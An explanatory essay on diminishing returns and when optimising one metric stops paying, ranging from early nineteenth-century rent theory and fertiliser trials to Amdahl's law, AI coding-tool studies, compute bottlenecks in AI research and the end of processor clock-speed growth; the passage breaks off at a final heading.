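# Diminishing returns to optimising a single metric, and whether they predict when the effort stops paying off

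## What diminishing returns are, and what it means for an effort to stop paying

Economists say production has diminishing returns when a producer keeps adding more of one input, holds the others fixed, and eventually gets less extra output from each addition. The same pattern appears outside farms and factories. Chip designers met it when they raised the clock speed of processors, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) meet it when they use more computation for training. People who notice diminishing returns often conclude that the effort will soon stop being worthwhile. The question is whether that conclusion follows, and what else a forecaster would need to know to predict when the effort will stop being worthwhile.

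Suppose a gardener fertilises her tomato plants to grow good food for her household. The fertiliser is the input, the quantity she increases. The weight of the crop is the metric, the number she uses to judge progress. Good food is the goal, which the metric is meant to serve. The metric and the goal usually improve together, but the crop can also get heavier with watery tomatoes that nobody eats. If she tries to feed her family by raising the weight of the crop and changing nothing else, her attempt is a reductive technical solution. That phrase is a description, not a standard term in economics or engineering.

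### The law and its condition

Suppose a gardener's first kilogram of fertiliser adds 10 kilograms of tomatoes, the second adds 6, the third adds 3 and the fourth adds nothing, while the fifth scorches the roots and reduces the crop by 2 kilograms. These changes are the marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of input. Through the third kilogram, returns are diminishing because the crop still grows, but by less each time. At the fourth, the gardener has reached a plateau, where the metric hardly improves. The fifth brings negative returns. People often say "we have hit diminishing returns" to mean that further effort is useless or harmful. That describes the fourth and fifth kilograms, but not the second and third, which still increase the crop.

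The law of diminishing returns holds that if a producer keeps raising one input while every other input stays fixed, then past some point each further unit adds less output than the last. On a farm the fixed input is land, and Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) shows why it matters by imagining a farmer whose returns never diminished. He could give up all but a small piece of his land, use all his labour and capital on that piece, and save nearly all his rent. Farmers do not do this because the small piece's output would not rise in proportion to the added labour and capital.

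Returns to scale, unlike marginal returns, measure how output changes when a producer raises all the inputs together. If a farm's output is the square root of the product of labour and land, each doubling of labour alone multiplies output by about 1.41, so each added worker adds less than the one before. Output doubles every time the farmer doubles both labour and land. The farm therefore has diminishing marginal returns to labour but constant returns to scale. Someone who looks only at labour might predict that growth will end sooner than it would if the farmer also added land.

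### Grain, rent and an early forecast

According to Econlib's *Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot*, Turgot (1727–1781), a Frenchman, was the first economist to recognise the law of diminishing returns. He described it in remarks on a prize essay about taxation, in a passage translated in Cannan's *The Origin of the Law of Diminishing Returns, 1813-15* (1892). Seed thrown on unprepared ground is almost entirely lost. Tilling once raises the crop, and returns may rise at first, with a second and third tilling increasing the crop far more than proportionally. Beyond the point where the harvest is largest relative to the outlay, more spending still adds to the harvest, "but less, and always less and less", until it adds nothing. Turgot compared the soil to a spring loaded with a series of equal weights. The first may hardly move it and the next ones bend it visibly, but eventually a weight that would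 once have bent it an inch bends it by at most a twenty-fourth of an inch.

His account had no influence in England, where high wartime grain prices led to the law of diminishing returns. The average price of a quarter of wheat (eight bushels) rose from 45 shillings in the 1770s to just over 99 shillings in 1810–14, and landowners fenced and ploughed poorer ground to profit from it. Parliament then had to decide whether to keep foreign grain out. Sir Henry Parnell, who chaired a Commons committee on the subject in 1813, argued that more capital in farming would produce more grain at lower cost, as it did in manufacturing. But landowners and surveyors told later committees that wheat from cold clay and former waste cost more to grow than wheat from good soil.

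Four writers drew the general rule from this experience at almost the same time. *On the origin of the theory of rent in economics* dates a pamphlet by Thomas Malthus to 10 February 1815, Edward West's essay to 13 February and Robert Torrens's to 24 February, and David Ricardo's essay appeared around then too. In West's example, from *Essay on the Application of Capital to Land*, £100 of capital on a piece of land returns £120, but £200 returns less than £240, perhaps £230. Total profit rises from £20 to £30, but the second £100 earns half as much as the first. His proof, which resembles Marshall's later one, is that if the yield of rich land kept rising in proportion as the number of labourers grew from 10 to 20, 30 or 100, nobody would have cultivated poor land.

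The four economists used the rule to explain rent. Grain of one quality sells at one price, which has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, so better land yields a surplus, which the landlord collects. Malthus, who favoured restricting grain imports, took high rents as a sign of national prosperity. Ricardo thought the surplus came out of the profits of farmers and manufacturers, and he opposed the restrictions. Torrens accepted this explanation for rents that arise when farming spreads to worse land but, unlike the other three, did not extend it to rents that arise from working the same land harder.

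West, Malthus and Ricardo used the law to forecast that farm labour would become less productive. West knew that the law's condition about other inputs might not hold. He distinguished the return to a given piece of work, such as ploughing an acre, from the return to a labourer, who could plough more acres with better machinery. Improvements might therefore outweigh the diminishing returns from the soil. He reasoned that they did not, since profits fell as nations grew rich, which he thought could happen only if farm labour was becoming less productive. Malthus and Ricardo also believed that improvements in farming came too seldom to keep up.

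In 1892 Cannan called West, Malthus and Ricardo "completely wrong" on this point. A steadily shrinking share of the population was producing the food, and he took that as sufficient proof that returns to farm labour had risen. A shrinking share is evidence about the average farm worker, while the forecast was about the last worker on the worst field, but it is still hard to reconcile with a general decline in returns. Cannan also found the gap in West's argument, where West hastily assumed that more productive labour must mean higher profits. Brue (1993), in *Retrospectives*, complains more broadly that the economists who expounded the law defined it loosely, often proved it weakly and rarely offered empirical evidence for it. None of these criticisms counts against the law when it is limited to fixed technique. West, Malthus and Ricardo had extrapolated a curve for fixed technique into a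 period when technique changed. Cannan thought West and Ricardo were right on the immediate policy question, since keeping out cheaper foreign grain makes a country's labour less productive whether or not returns fall over time.

### Where the effort stops paying

West's pamphlet also contains the beginnings of an answer about when to stop. He imagined a farm where £100 spent on the best ten acres returns 20 per cent, on the next ten 19 per cent, and on the ten after that 18 per cent. The farmer should stop adding capital to the best ten acres once another £100 there would earn less than 19 per cent, because the next ten acres would then return more. To find that point, the farmer has to know both how returns fall on the best ten acres and what the money could earn elsewhere.

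The general version takes a few lines of algebra. Let x be the amount of input and let the metric be y = x^a, with a between 0 and 1, so that returns diminish from the start and never reach zero. Let each unit of the metric be worth v and each unit of input cost c. The net gain is

v x^a − c x.

One more unit of input brings in about a v x^(a−1) and costs c. As x grows the first quantity shrinks and the second does not, so the net gain is largest where they are equal:

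a v x^(a−1) = c, which gives x* = (a v / c)^(1/(1−a)).

The stopping point x* is the level of input at which one more unit adds as much cost as benefit. When a = 0.5, x* = (v / 2c)², as a few cases illustrate.

| Value per unit of metric (v) | Cost per unit of input (c) | Stopping point (x*) | Metric at that point | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2,500 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 200 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
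| 100 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |

The curve is the same in all three rows, but its shape alone does not determine the stopping point, which also depends on the value of the output and the price of the input. Doubling the value or halving the price quadruples the stopping point. At x = 2,500 the marginal return is a fiftieth of what it was at x = 1, and someone who quit there because of that fall would be right only in the first row.

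The exponent a determines how far the stopping point moves when v/c changes. Doubling v/c multiplies x* by 2^(1/(1−a)), which is about 2.2 when a = 0.1, 4 when a = 0.5, and 1,024 when a = 0.9. When returns diminish quickly (low a), a forecaster can misjudge the value of the output and still be roughly right about when to stop, but when they diminish slowly (high a), even a small error about value makes the forecast badly wrong.

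"Stops paying" can also mean that the whole effort has lost money. In the first row, that happens only past x = 10,000, where total cost equals total benefit. Between 2,500 and 10,000, each added unit loses money but the project as a whole is still profitable, so an accountant looking only at totals would see nothing wrong until long after the right point to stop.

The wartime grain boom is a rough historical case of a shift in v. England's soil had not changed, but wheat was worth far more, and landowners extended cultivation. Cannan counts 738 enclosure bills in the twenty years to 1795 and 1,807 in the twenty years after, though enclosing land did not always mean ploughing it, and the population was also growing. A Wiltshire landowner described a stopping point that moved with the price when he told the Lords committee that, with wheat at 80 shillings, farmers would withdraw their capital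 from the inferior soils.

### Technological fixes

The formula takes v as given, so it assumes that a higher metric serves the goal. An older debate concerns when that assumption is safe. Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the optimistic side its best-known defence. *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966) describes a technological fix as a technical remedy that removes a social problem, or makes it easier to solve, without first requiring people to change their attitudes. For example, persuading millions of drivers to take care is slow, but engineers can build cars in which crashes injure fewer people. Similarly, people who have a doctor fit a contraceptive device decide once instead of deciding to take a pill every day.

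Part of the appeal is that engineers can tell whether they have succeeded. Weinberg (1966) wrote in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?* that a rocket reaches orbit or blows up on the pad, whereas nobody can say when a city has been renewed enough. His favourite case was desalting seawater with nuclear power, where the number to reduce was the cost of a thousand gallons. He put the theoretical minimum, for energy alone, at about half a cent. City water cost 20 to 25 cents, and farmers would need it for under 10, so how far engineers should cut the cost depended on whether they meant to supply cities or farms. Weinberg expected huge desalting plants on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years.

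He conceded to his critics that fixes tend to be incomplete and unstable, and that they replace one social problem with another. He thought they would never replace social engineering, by which he meant changing behaviour through law, education and organisation, but that they could widen the options and gain time.

In a 2008 *Nature* article, Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson tried to predict where technological fixes would work, using three rules set out in Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. The technology must largely embody the cause and effect linking the problem to its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by relatively uncontroversial criteria. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines satisfy all three rules, and they work reliably even in a badly organised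 health system. The teaching of reading satisfies none of them well. No method has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence of improvement even over a century. Hill reports in *Three rules for technological fixes* that, on climate change, the rules led Sarewitz and Nelson to favour research on machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air over research on low-carbon energy.

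Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither sufficient for technical advance, because research is too uncertain, nor necessary. Their counterexample is Alessandro Volta's electric battery, which he arrived at partly by accident, without a body of theory or a standard device to improve. The example is limited evidence against the rules, since Volta was not trying to fix a social problem, and Sarewitz and Nelson were writing about what a funder can reasonably expect in the short or medium term. Almudi and colleagues still use the rules to screen out unpromising routes. For a forecaster, the larger gap is that none of the three rules accounts for cost, so a technology could satisfy them all and improve steadily for decades, yet still cost more than the remedy is worth.

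### Inputs and metrics in AI

In AI, the computation used to train or run a model is an input, a benchmark score is a metric, and the goal is usually some form of useful work. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can then write answers, essays or computer code. In reinforcement learning, a further way of training, the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to produce an answer, and a developer can increase it without retraining by letting the model work longer on each problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers.

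## Bottlenecks: when the parts left unimproved set the limit

Returns to one input often fall because another input, held fixed, is a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole system when other parts improve. A forecaster who can measure the bottleneck can sometimes calculate how far an effort can go long before it gets there.

### Nitrogen, phosphorus and the law of the minimum

Around 1840 Carl Sprengel proposed that a plant's growth depends on whichever nutrient is scarcest relative to its needs, so adding more of a plentiful nutrient does nothing. Justus von Liebig later popularised the rule, which is now called Liebig's law of the minimum. If N is the yield the available nitrogen could support and P is the yield the available phosphorus could support, the actual yield is the smaller of the two, min(N, P). As a farmer adds nitrogen, the yield climbs steadily until it reaches P and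 then stays there.

Real crops are less tidy. Researchers at Tribune, Kansas, have grown irrigated corn with different amounts of fertiliser since 1961, and Schlegel and Bond (2021), in *Long-Term Nitrogen and Phosphorus Fertilization of Irrigated Corn*, give these average yields for 2011–2020, in bushels an acre:

| Nitrogen (pounds an acre) | No phosphate | 40 pounds of phosphate | 80 pounds of phosphate |
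|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 87 | 90 |
| 40 | 100 | 150 | 146 |
| 80 | 117 | 187 | 184 |
| 120 | 107 | 204 | 210 |
| 160 | 133 | 209 | 218 |
| 200 | 154 | 205 | 225 |

With 40 pounds of phosphate, the first 40 pounds of nitrogen add 63 bushels, and the next four additions change the yield by 37, 17, 5 and −4. Returns diminish and then the yield levels off. But the return to nitrogen depends heavily on phosphate. The first 80 pounds of nitrogen add 39 bushels without phosphate and 100 bushels with 40 pounds of it. Phosphate by itself adds only 9 to 12 bushels. The researchers also tried adding potassium, but the soil already had plenty, and they saw no benefit in 30 years, as Liebig's law would suggest. They dropped it in 1992.

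The nitrogen results do not fit the strict law. On plots with 40 pounds of nitrogen and no phosphate, adding 40 pounds of phosphate raised the yield by 50 bushels, so phosphorus was the tighter limit. Adding another 40 pounds of nitrogen instead still raised it by 17 bushels. If only the scarcest nutrient mattered, the extra nitrogen would have added nothing.

With phosphate, 120 pounds of nitrogen produced more than 200 bushels. On the plots without phosphate, yields fell from 117 to 107 bushels as nitrogen rose from 80 to 120 pounds, so a farmer who tested only those plots could easily have concluded, wrongly, that more nitrogen could not raise yields further.

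### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument about machines. Suppose a job takes one hour, and engineers can speed up a share p of it by a factor s. The rest still takes 1 − p hours, and the improved part now takes p/s hours. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If engineers can speed up 80 per cent of the job, so that p = 0.8, the formula gives:

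| Speed-up of the improved part (s) | New time, in hours | Overall speed-up (S) | Share of the new time spent on the unimproved part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.57 | 71% |
| 100 | 0.208 | 4.81 | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 5.00 | 100% |

However fast the improved part becomes, the job still takes at least 0.2 hours, so the speedup can't exceed 1/(1 − p) = 5. An engineer can calculate this ceiling before improving anything, but when p is large, a small error in p changes the result a lot. If she estimates p as 0.98 and it is actually 0.99, she predicts a ceiling of 50 instead of 100.

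Returns do not always diminish under Amdahl's law. Suppose a program spends three seconds on part A and one second on part B. An engineer who first makes B five times faster saves 0.8 seconds. If she then makes A twice as fast, she saves 1.5 seconds. The second improvement saves more time because she started with the part that took less time to run.

The law also assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger computers take on bigger problems. If a machine with ten processors spends a fifth of its time on steps that can't be divided among them, it does 0.2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 times as much work as one processor would in the same time. With 100 processors and the same division of time, the figure is 80.2, and it keeps rising as processors are added. So whether extra processors stop helping depends on whether the goal is to finish the same job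 sooner or to do larger jobs. Gustafson's version requires that the indivisible steps do not grow with the job.

### When one input can replace another

Under Liebig's law, no amount of nitrogen makes up for missing phosphorus. In most production, however, more of one input can partly make up for a lack of another. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If the price of one input rises by 1 per cent relative to another, a cost-minimising producer shifts the ratio between them by σ per cent towards the one that has become relatively cheaper.

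The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function puts this into a formula. Let K be the input that someone increases, L the input that stays fixed, and γ a weight between 0 and 1. Output is

F = (γ K^r + (1 − γ) L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

When σ is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks towards zero as K grows, and output approaches a ceiling of (1 − γ)^(1/r) × L, which depends on the fixed input. When σ is above 1, r is positive, so K^r and output both grow without limit. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ), which also has no ceiling.

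Both earlier laws are special cases of the CES formula. When σ = 0.5 (so r = −1) and L = 1, the formula is Amdahl's law with K in place of s and γ in place of p. As σ approaches 0, the formula approaches Liebig's min(K, L). The next table shows the factor by which output grows when K rises from 1 and L stays at 1, with γ = 0.8.

| σ | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1.71 |
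| 0.5 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 6.31 | 39.8 | None |
| 2 | 1.77 | 7.45 | 67.2 | None |

Returns diminish in all four rows, but only the top two have a ceiling, so knowing that each addition yields less than the last isn't enough to tell whether a ceiling exists. Early data may not help much. After K doubles, output at σ = 0.5, which can never pass 5, differs by about 4 per cent from output at σ = 1, which has no limit. Noise in most real measurements would hide a difference that small.

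### O-rings and weak links

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model in which making a product takes many steps and a mistake at any step can ruin it. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, and output is proportional to all the qualities multiplied together. With ten steps at 0.9 each, output is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent of its maximum. Perfecting one step raises that only to 39 per cent. Work on that step can add no more because its quality cannot exceed 1, and Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one careful worker with several careless ones.

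Improving the steps in turn brings larger and larger gains, the opposite of what happens when one step is improved further and further. Perfecting the first of the ten steps adds 4 percentage points of output, but perfecting the tenth, once the others are perfect, adds 10. Kremer used this to explain why skilled workers gather in the same firms. A careful worker is worth more where the others are careful too.

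Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, extended the idea to whole economies in 2011, using an elasticity of substitution below 1. Poor electricity supply or transport, for example, can hold back every industry that depends on it. He has since applied the model to automation. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and he argues that growth will speed up greatly only after automation has removed the vast majority of the weak links. His simplest example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite supply of software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer, which is the same limit that Amdahl's law gives: 1/(1 − 0.02) ≈ 1.02.

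Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a model in which firms gradually automate the production of both goods and ideas, and fitted it to US history. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's, so automating a task keeps raising output for years afterwards. According to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, automation accounts for around half of past growth. Yet in an earlier draft Jones and Tonetti calculated that the coming acceleration would raise output by only 4 per cent by 2040 and 19 per cent by 2060, because the tasks people still do would limit the gains from the rest. The March 2026 draft still includes a warning that its numbers may change.

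Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this assumption about weak links. The forecasts also depend heavily on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in the critical blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 per cent by then, partly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider. People who agree that tasks complement one another can therefore still disagree about when weak links will limit growth.

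### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because programmers leave a record at each stage of their work. On GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, a developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. Eventually someone packages the project as a release for users.

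Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on assigned tasks. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared their later output. Using all three kinds of tool raised lines of code 17.3 times, commits 2.8 times and pull requests 2.5 times, but the number of projects a developer worked on rose only 1.5 times and releases 1.3 times. Autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, on its own raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.

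Demirer and colleagues find that an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort at the next stage fits this pattern. In a single-stage CES model with that elasticity and γ = 0.8, a tenfold increase in one input takes output almost to its ceiling. Their own model has several stages, but there too, unlimited AI code would produce only a finite number of releases. The estimate assumes that human work downstream caused the shortfall. An extra line of AI-written code may instead be worth less than a line the developer would have written, and the study has only indirect evidence about quality. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

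Releases are closer to the goal than lines of code, but a release is worth little if nobody uses it. The same economists counted new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. New applications increased sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or users may need time to find them, and the data are consistent with either explanation. If users are slow to find them, discovery is a further bottleneck that improvements in writing code would not remove.

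A company can also get round a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

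The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total number of pull requests grew, the number with a substantive human review still rose about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers did. Careful human review therefore stayed scarce, and the company reduced the need for it.

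It is hard to tell whether the company lost anything by this. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, but reversals miss many defects, and maintenance problems may take longer to appear. It is also uncertain how much AI contributed to the doubling, because developers chose when to adopt it. He and colleagues' preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at April 2026 levels of use. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted give average gains of roughly 14 to 18 per cent, with weak statistical support. The researchers think these figures understate a gain that grows with use.

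The company's spending on Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew by a factor of about 1.7, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The spending could still be worthwhile. At $856 a month, a developer who opens 44 pull requests uses about $19 of Claude Code for each one, and an extra pull request could be worth far more.

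### Researchers and computation in AI laboratories

AI research needs people to come up with experiments and computing power to run them. If those two inputs are poor substitutes, adding researchers will eventually achieve little unless computing power grows too. The same would hold for AI systems that take over researchers' work, so how much they could speed up AI research depends partly on the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs.

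Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 firm-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If firms could easily use computation in place of people, they should have bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu therefore regressed the logarithm of research computation per employee on the logarithm of wages relative to the price of computation, and the slope is their estimate of σ.

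This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu also tried a model in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. In that model the elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements, like nutrients in Liebig's law.

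The estimates differ because the price of a unit of computation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Each generation of models used much more training compute, so experiments near the frontier also needed more, and their cost grew faster than wages. In both estimates, firms spent a rising share of their money on computation. If the input is measured as computation, they spent a larger share on something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do with a good substitute. If it is measured as experiments, they spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when there is no good substitute.

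Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation in each firm and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. The first has better data behind it, but allowing for the size of the largest models lowered the estimate from 2.58 to −0.10, when it should have stayed about the same if computation alone were the right input.

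The answer may also change over time. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size, they can run a thousand times as many. If AI systems became better than people at drawing conclusions from small experiments, computation would limit research less, even without new chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of human labour and training data as other possible limits, so a good estimate of σ for computation would answer only part of the question.

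### Calculating the ceiling, and moving it

A forecaster can calculate a numerical limit from a bottleneck, but not from the general law of diminishing returns. If 20 per cent of a job's time is fixed, the job can never run more than five times as fast, however much engineers speed up the rest. The forecaster needs to measure the fixed share by time rather than by number of steps. If human review is one of ten steps in writing software but takes half the time, speeding up everything else can make the work at most twice as fast, not ten times. When inputs can partly replace each other, the forecaster also needs the elasticity of substitution, which could be anywhere between 0 and 2.58 according to the AI research data.

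The effort will usually stop being worthwhile before it reaches the ceiling. In the example with p = 0.8, raising s from 10 to 20 saves 0.04 hours, and cutting the unimproved part by a fifth saves the same amount. An engineer should choose whichever takes less effort, just as West's farmer moved his capital to the next ten acres once it would earn a better return there.

Improving the other part also raises the ceiling. If engineers halve the unimproved part from 0.2 to 0.1 hours while s stays at 10, the overall speed-up rises from 3.57 to 5.56, and the limit rises from 5 to 10. Phosphate raised the limit on gains from nitrogen in Kansas, and automated review raised the limit for pull requests at the software company, if the code proves as good as before. Anyone who forecasts that an effort will stop at the ceiling is therefore also forecasting that nobody will find a cheap way to improve,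 replace or avoid the part that sets it. The formula doesn't show whether someone will. That depends on how much people stand to gain by removing the bottleneck, and the gain grows as everything else improves. In the example, the unimproved part takes a fifth of the time at the start and 71 per cent of it once the rest runs ten times as fast.

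## Side costs: processor clock speed and supersonic airliners

Some efforts stop before a bottleneck caps the result. Engineers could still raise the metric, but doing so has drawbacks, such as more heat, fuel use or noise, and eventually these outweigh the benefit. Chip makers largely stopped raising clock speed for this reason in the mid-2000s, and similar drawbacks kept supersonic airliners rare.

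A small change to the earlier formula for the stopping point shows how this works. Let s be speed, and suppose each unit of speed is worth v no matter how fast the machine already is, so the benefit has no diminishing returns at all. If the side cost is c s³, the net gain is

v s − c s³,

which is largest at s* = (v / 3c)^(1/2). Someone who recorded only speed and its benefits would see no sign of the stop, because the last unit of speed is worth as much as the first. The steep side cost also makes the stopping point fairly stable, as quickly diminishing returns did in the earlier formula. Doubling v raises s* by only 41 per cent.

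### Power and clock speed

A processor's clock is a signal that sets the pace of its work. At 3 gigahertz (GHz) it ticks three billion times a second. The work is done by transistors, tiny electrical switches that use energy when they switch and turn it into heat. The power they use for switching is roughly

P = C V² f,

where C is capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Doubling the frequency alone doubles the power. But transistors switch faster at a higher voltage, so a designer who wants a faster clock from the same transistors often has to raise the voltage too. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency, and a 10 per cent faster clock takes 33 per cent more power.

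Intel's products show a similar pattern, though a less steep one. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) cites a comparison of Intel designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, adjusted for differences in manufacturing technology. Power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to an exponent of 1.73. The Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the 486 but used 23 times the power.

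### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, making transistors smaller offset much of the extra heat from higher clock speeds. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out the effects of dividing a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor, κ. From one generation of chips to the next, κ is typically about 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4 and it can switch 1.4 times as fast, and these two changes cancel out in the power it uses. That power also depends on the square of the voltage, which halves, so each transistor uses half the power. With twice as many transistors in the same area, the chip produces as much heat per unit of area as before.

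The table compares this with a generation in which the voltage stays fixed. Each figure is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| | Voltage falls | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

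Dennard's team tested the rules by building transistors in two sizes, one a fifth the size of the other. The two behaved much alike once the researchers adjusted voltage and current by a factor of five.

Chip makers never followed the recipe exactly. Horowitz (2014) finds that in the 1990s voltage fell only with about the square root of transistor size, while clock frequency rose with about the square of the scaling factor. At those rates, the power formula gives a doubling of power per unit of area each generation. Designers got the extra frequency by doing less work in each clock cycle. The National Research Council measures a cycle by the time a basic logic circuit takes to switch, and reports that cycles shrank from 60–90 switching times in the late 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–04.

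### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. The amount depends on its threshold voltage, the voltage at which it turns on. According to the National Research Council, leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Designers could ignore the leakage when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but lowering the threshold to 300 millivolts would multiply it by about 100,000. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the leak comes from electrons with enough heat energy to get over the barrier, and that energy depends on temperature. Refrigerating the chip would reduce the leak, but for most computers the drawbacks would outweigh the benefit.

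Lowering the supply voltage alone would have slowed the chip, because a transistor's speed depends on the gap between the supply and threshold voltages. By the 90-nanometre generation of chips, in the mid-2000s, there was little left to gain from adjusting either voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, concluded that high-performance chips running at 1 to 1.2 volts had reached the best threshold for that supply. Lowering both voltages further in the next generation would increase total power for the same performance. Like West's farmer, designers had reached a stopping point, where the power saved by lowering the supply voltage just matched the power lost to extra leakage.

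If engineers had kept shrinking transistors and speeding up the clock at a fixed voltage, heat per unit of area would have doubled every generation, as in the table. The National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts, and some chips were already close to it.

### The clock-speed plateau

Intel's 486 ran at 25 megahertz in 1989, and its fastest Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004. Clock speed had doubled about every two years, and at that rate it would have passed 100 GHz by 2014. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares a 2004 Pentium 4 with an Intel desktop chip from about ten years later. The later chip ran only marginally faster, but it had about 1.4 billion transistors instead of 125 million, and its rated power was 88 watts instead of 115. Transistors kept getting smaller, though shrinking them took more and more research. Clock speed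 has risen slowly since, and in 2023 Intel began selling a desktop chip that could reach 6 GHz in short bursts.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled two designs, Tejas for desktop computers and Jayhawk for servers, and moved to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. A spokesperson quoted by Semiconductor Digest (2004) described this as "reprioritizing our resources", but R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* linked the decision to power consumption and to difficulties in making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres. IBM's Bernard Meyerson said of the industry as a whole that "classical scaling is dead" (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*).

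Because a core's power use rises faster than its performance, two slower cores can do more work than one fast core. If power scales with performance to an exponent of 1.73, a core slowed to 67 per cent of its performance uses half the power. Two such cores do 1.34 times as much work as the original for the same power, provided the job divides evenly between them. When part of the job can't be divided, Amdahl's law limits the gain. In 2011 the National Research Council expected multicore chips to reach power limits too within a few years.

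### Who forecast the stop

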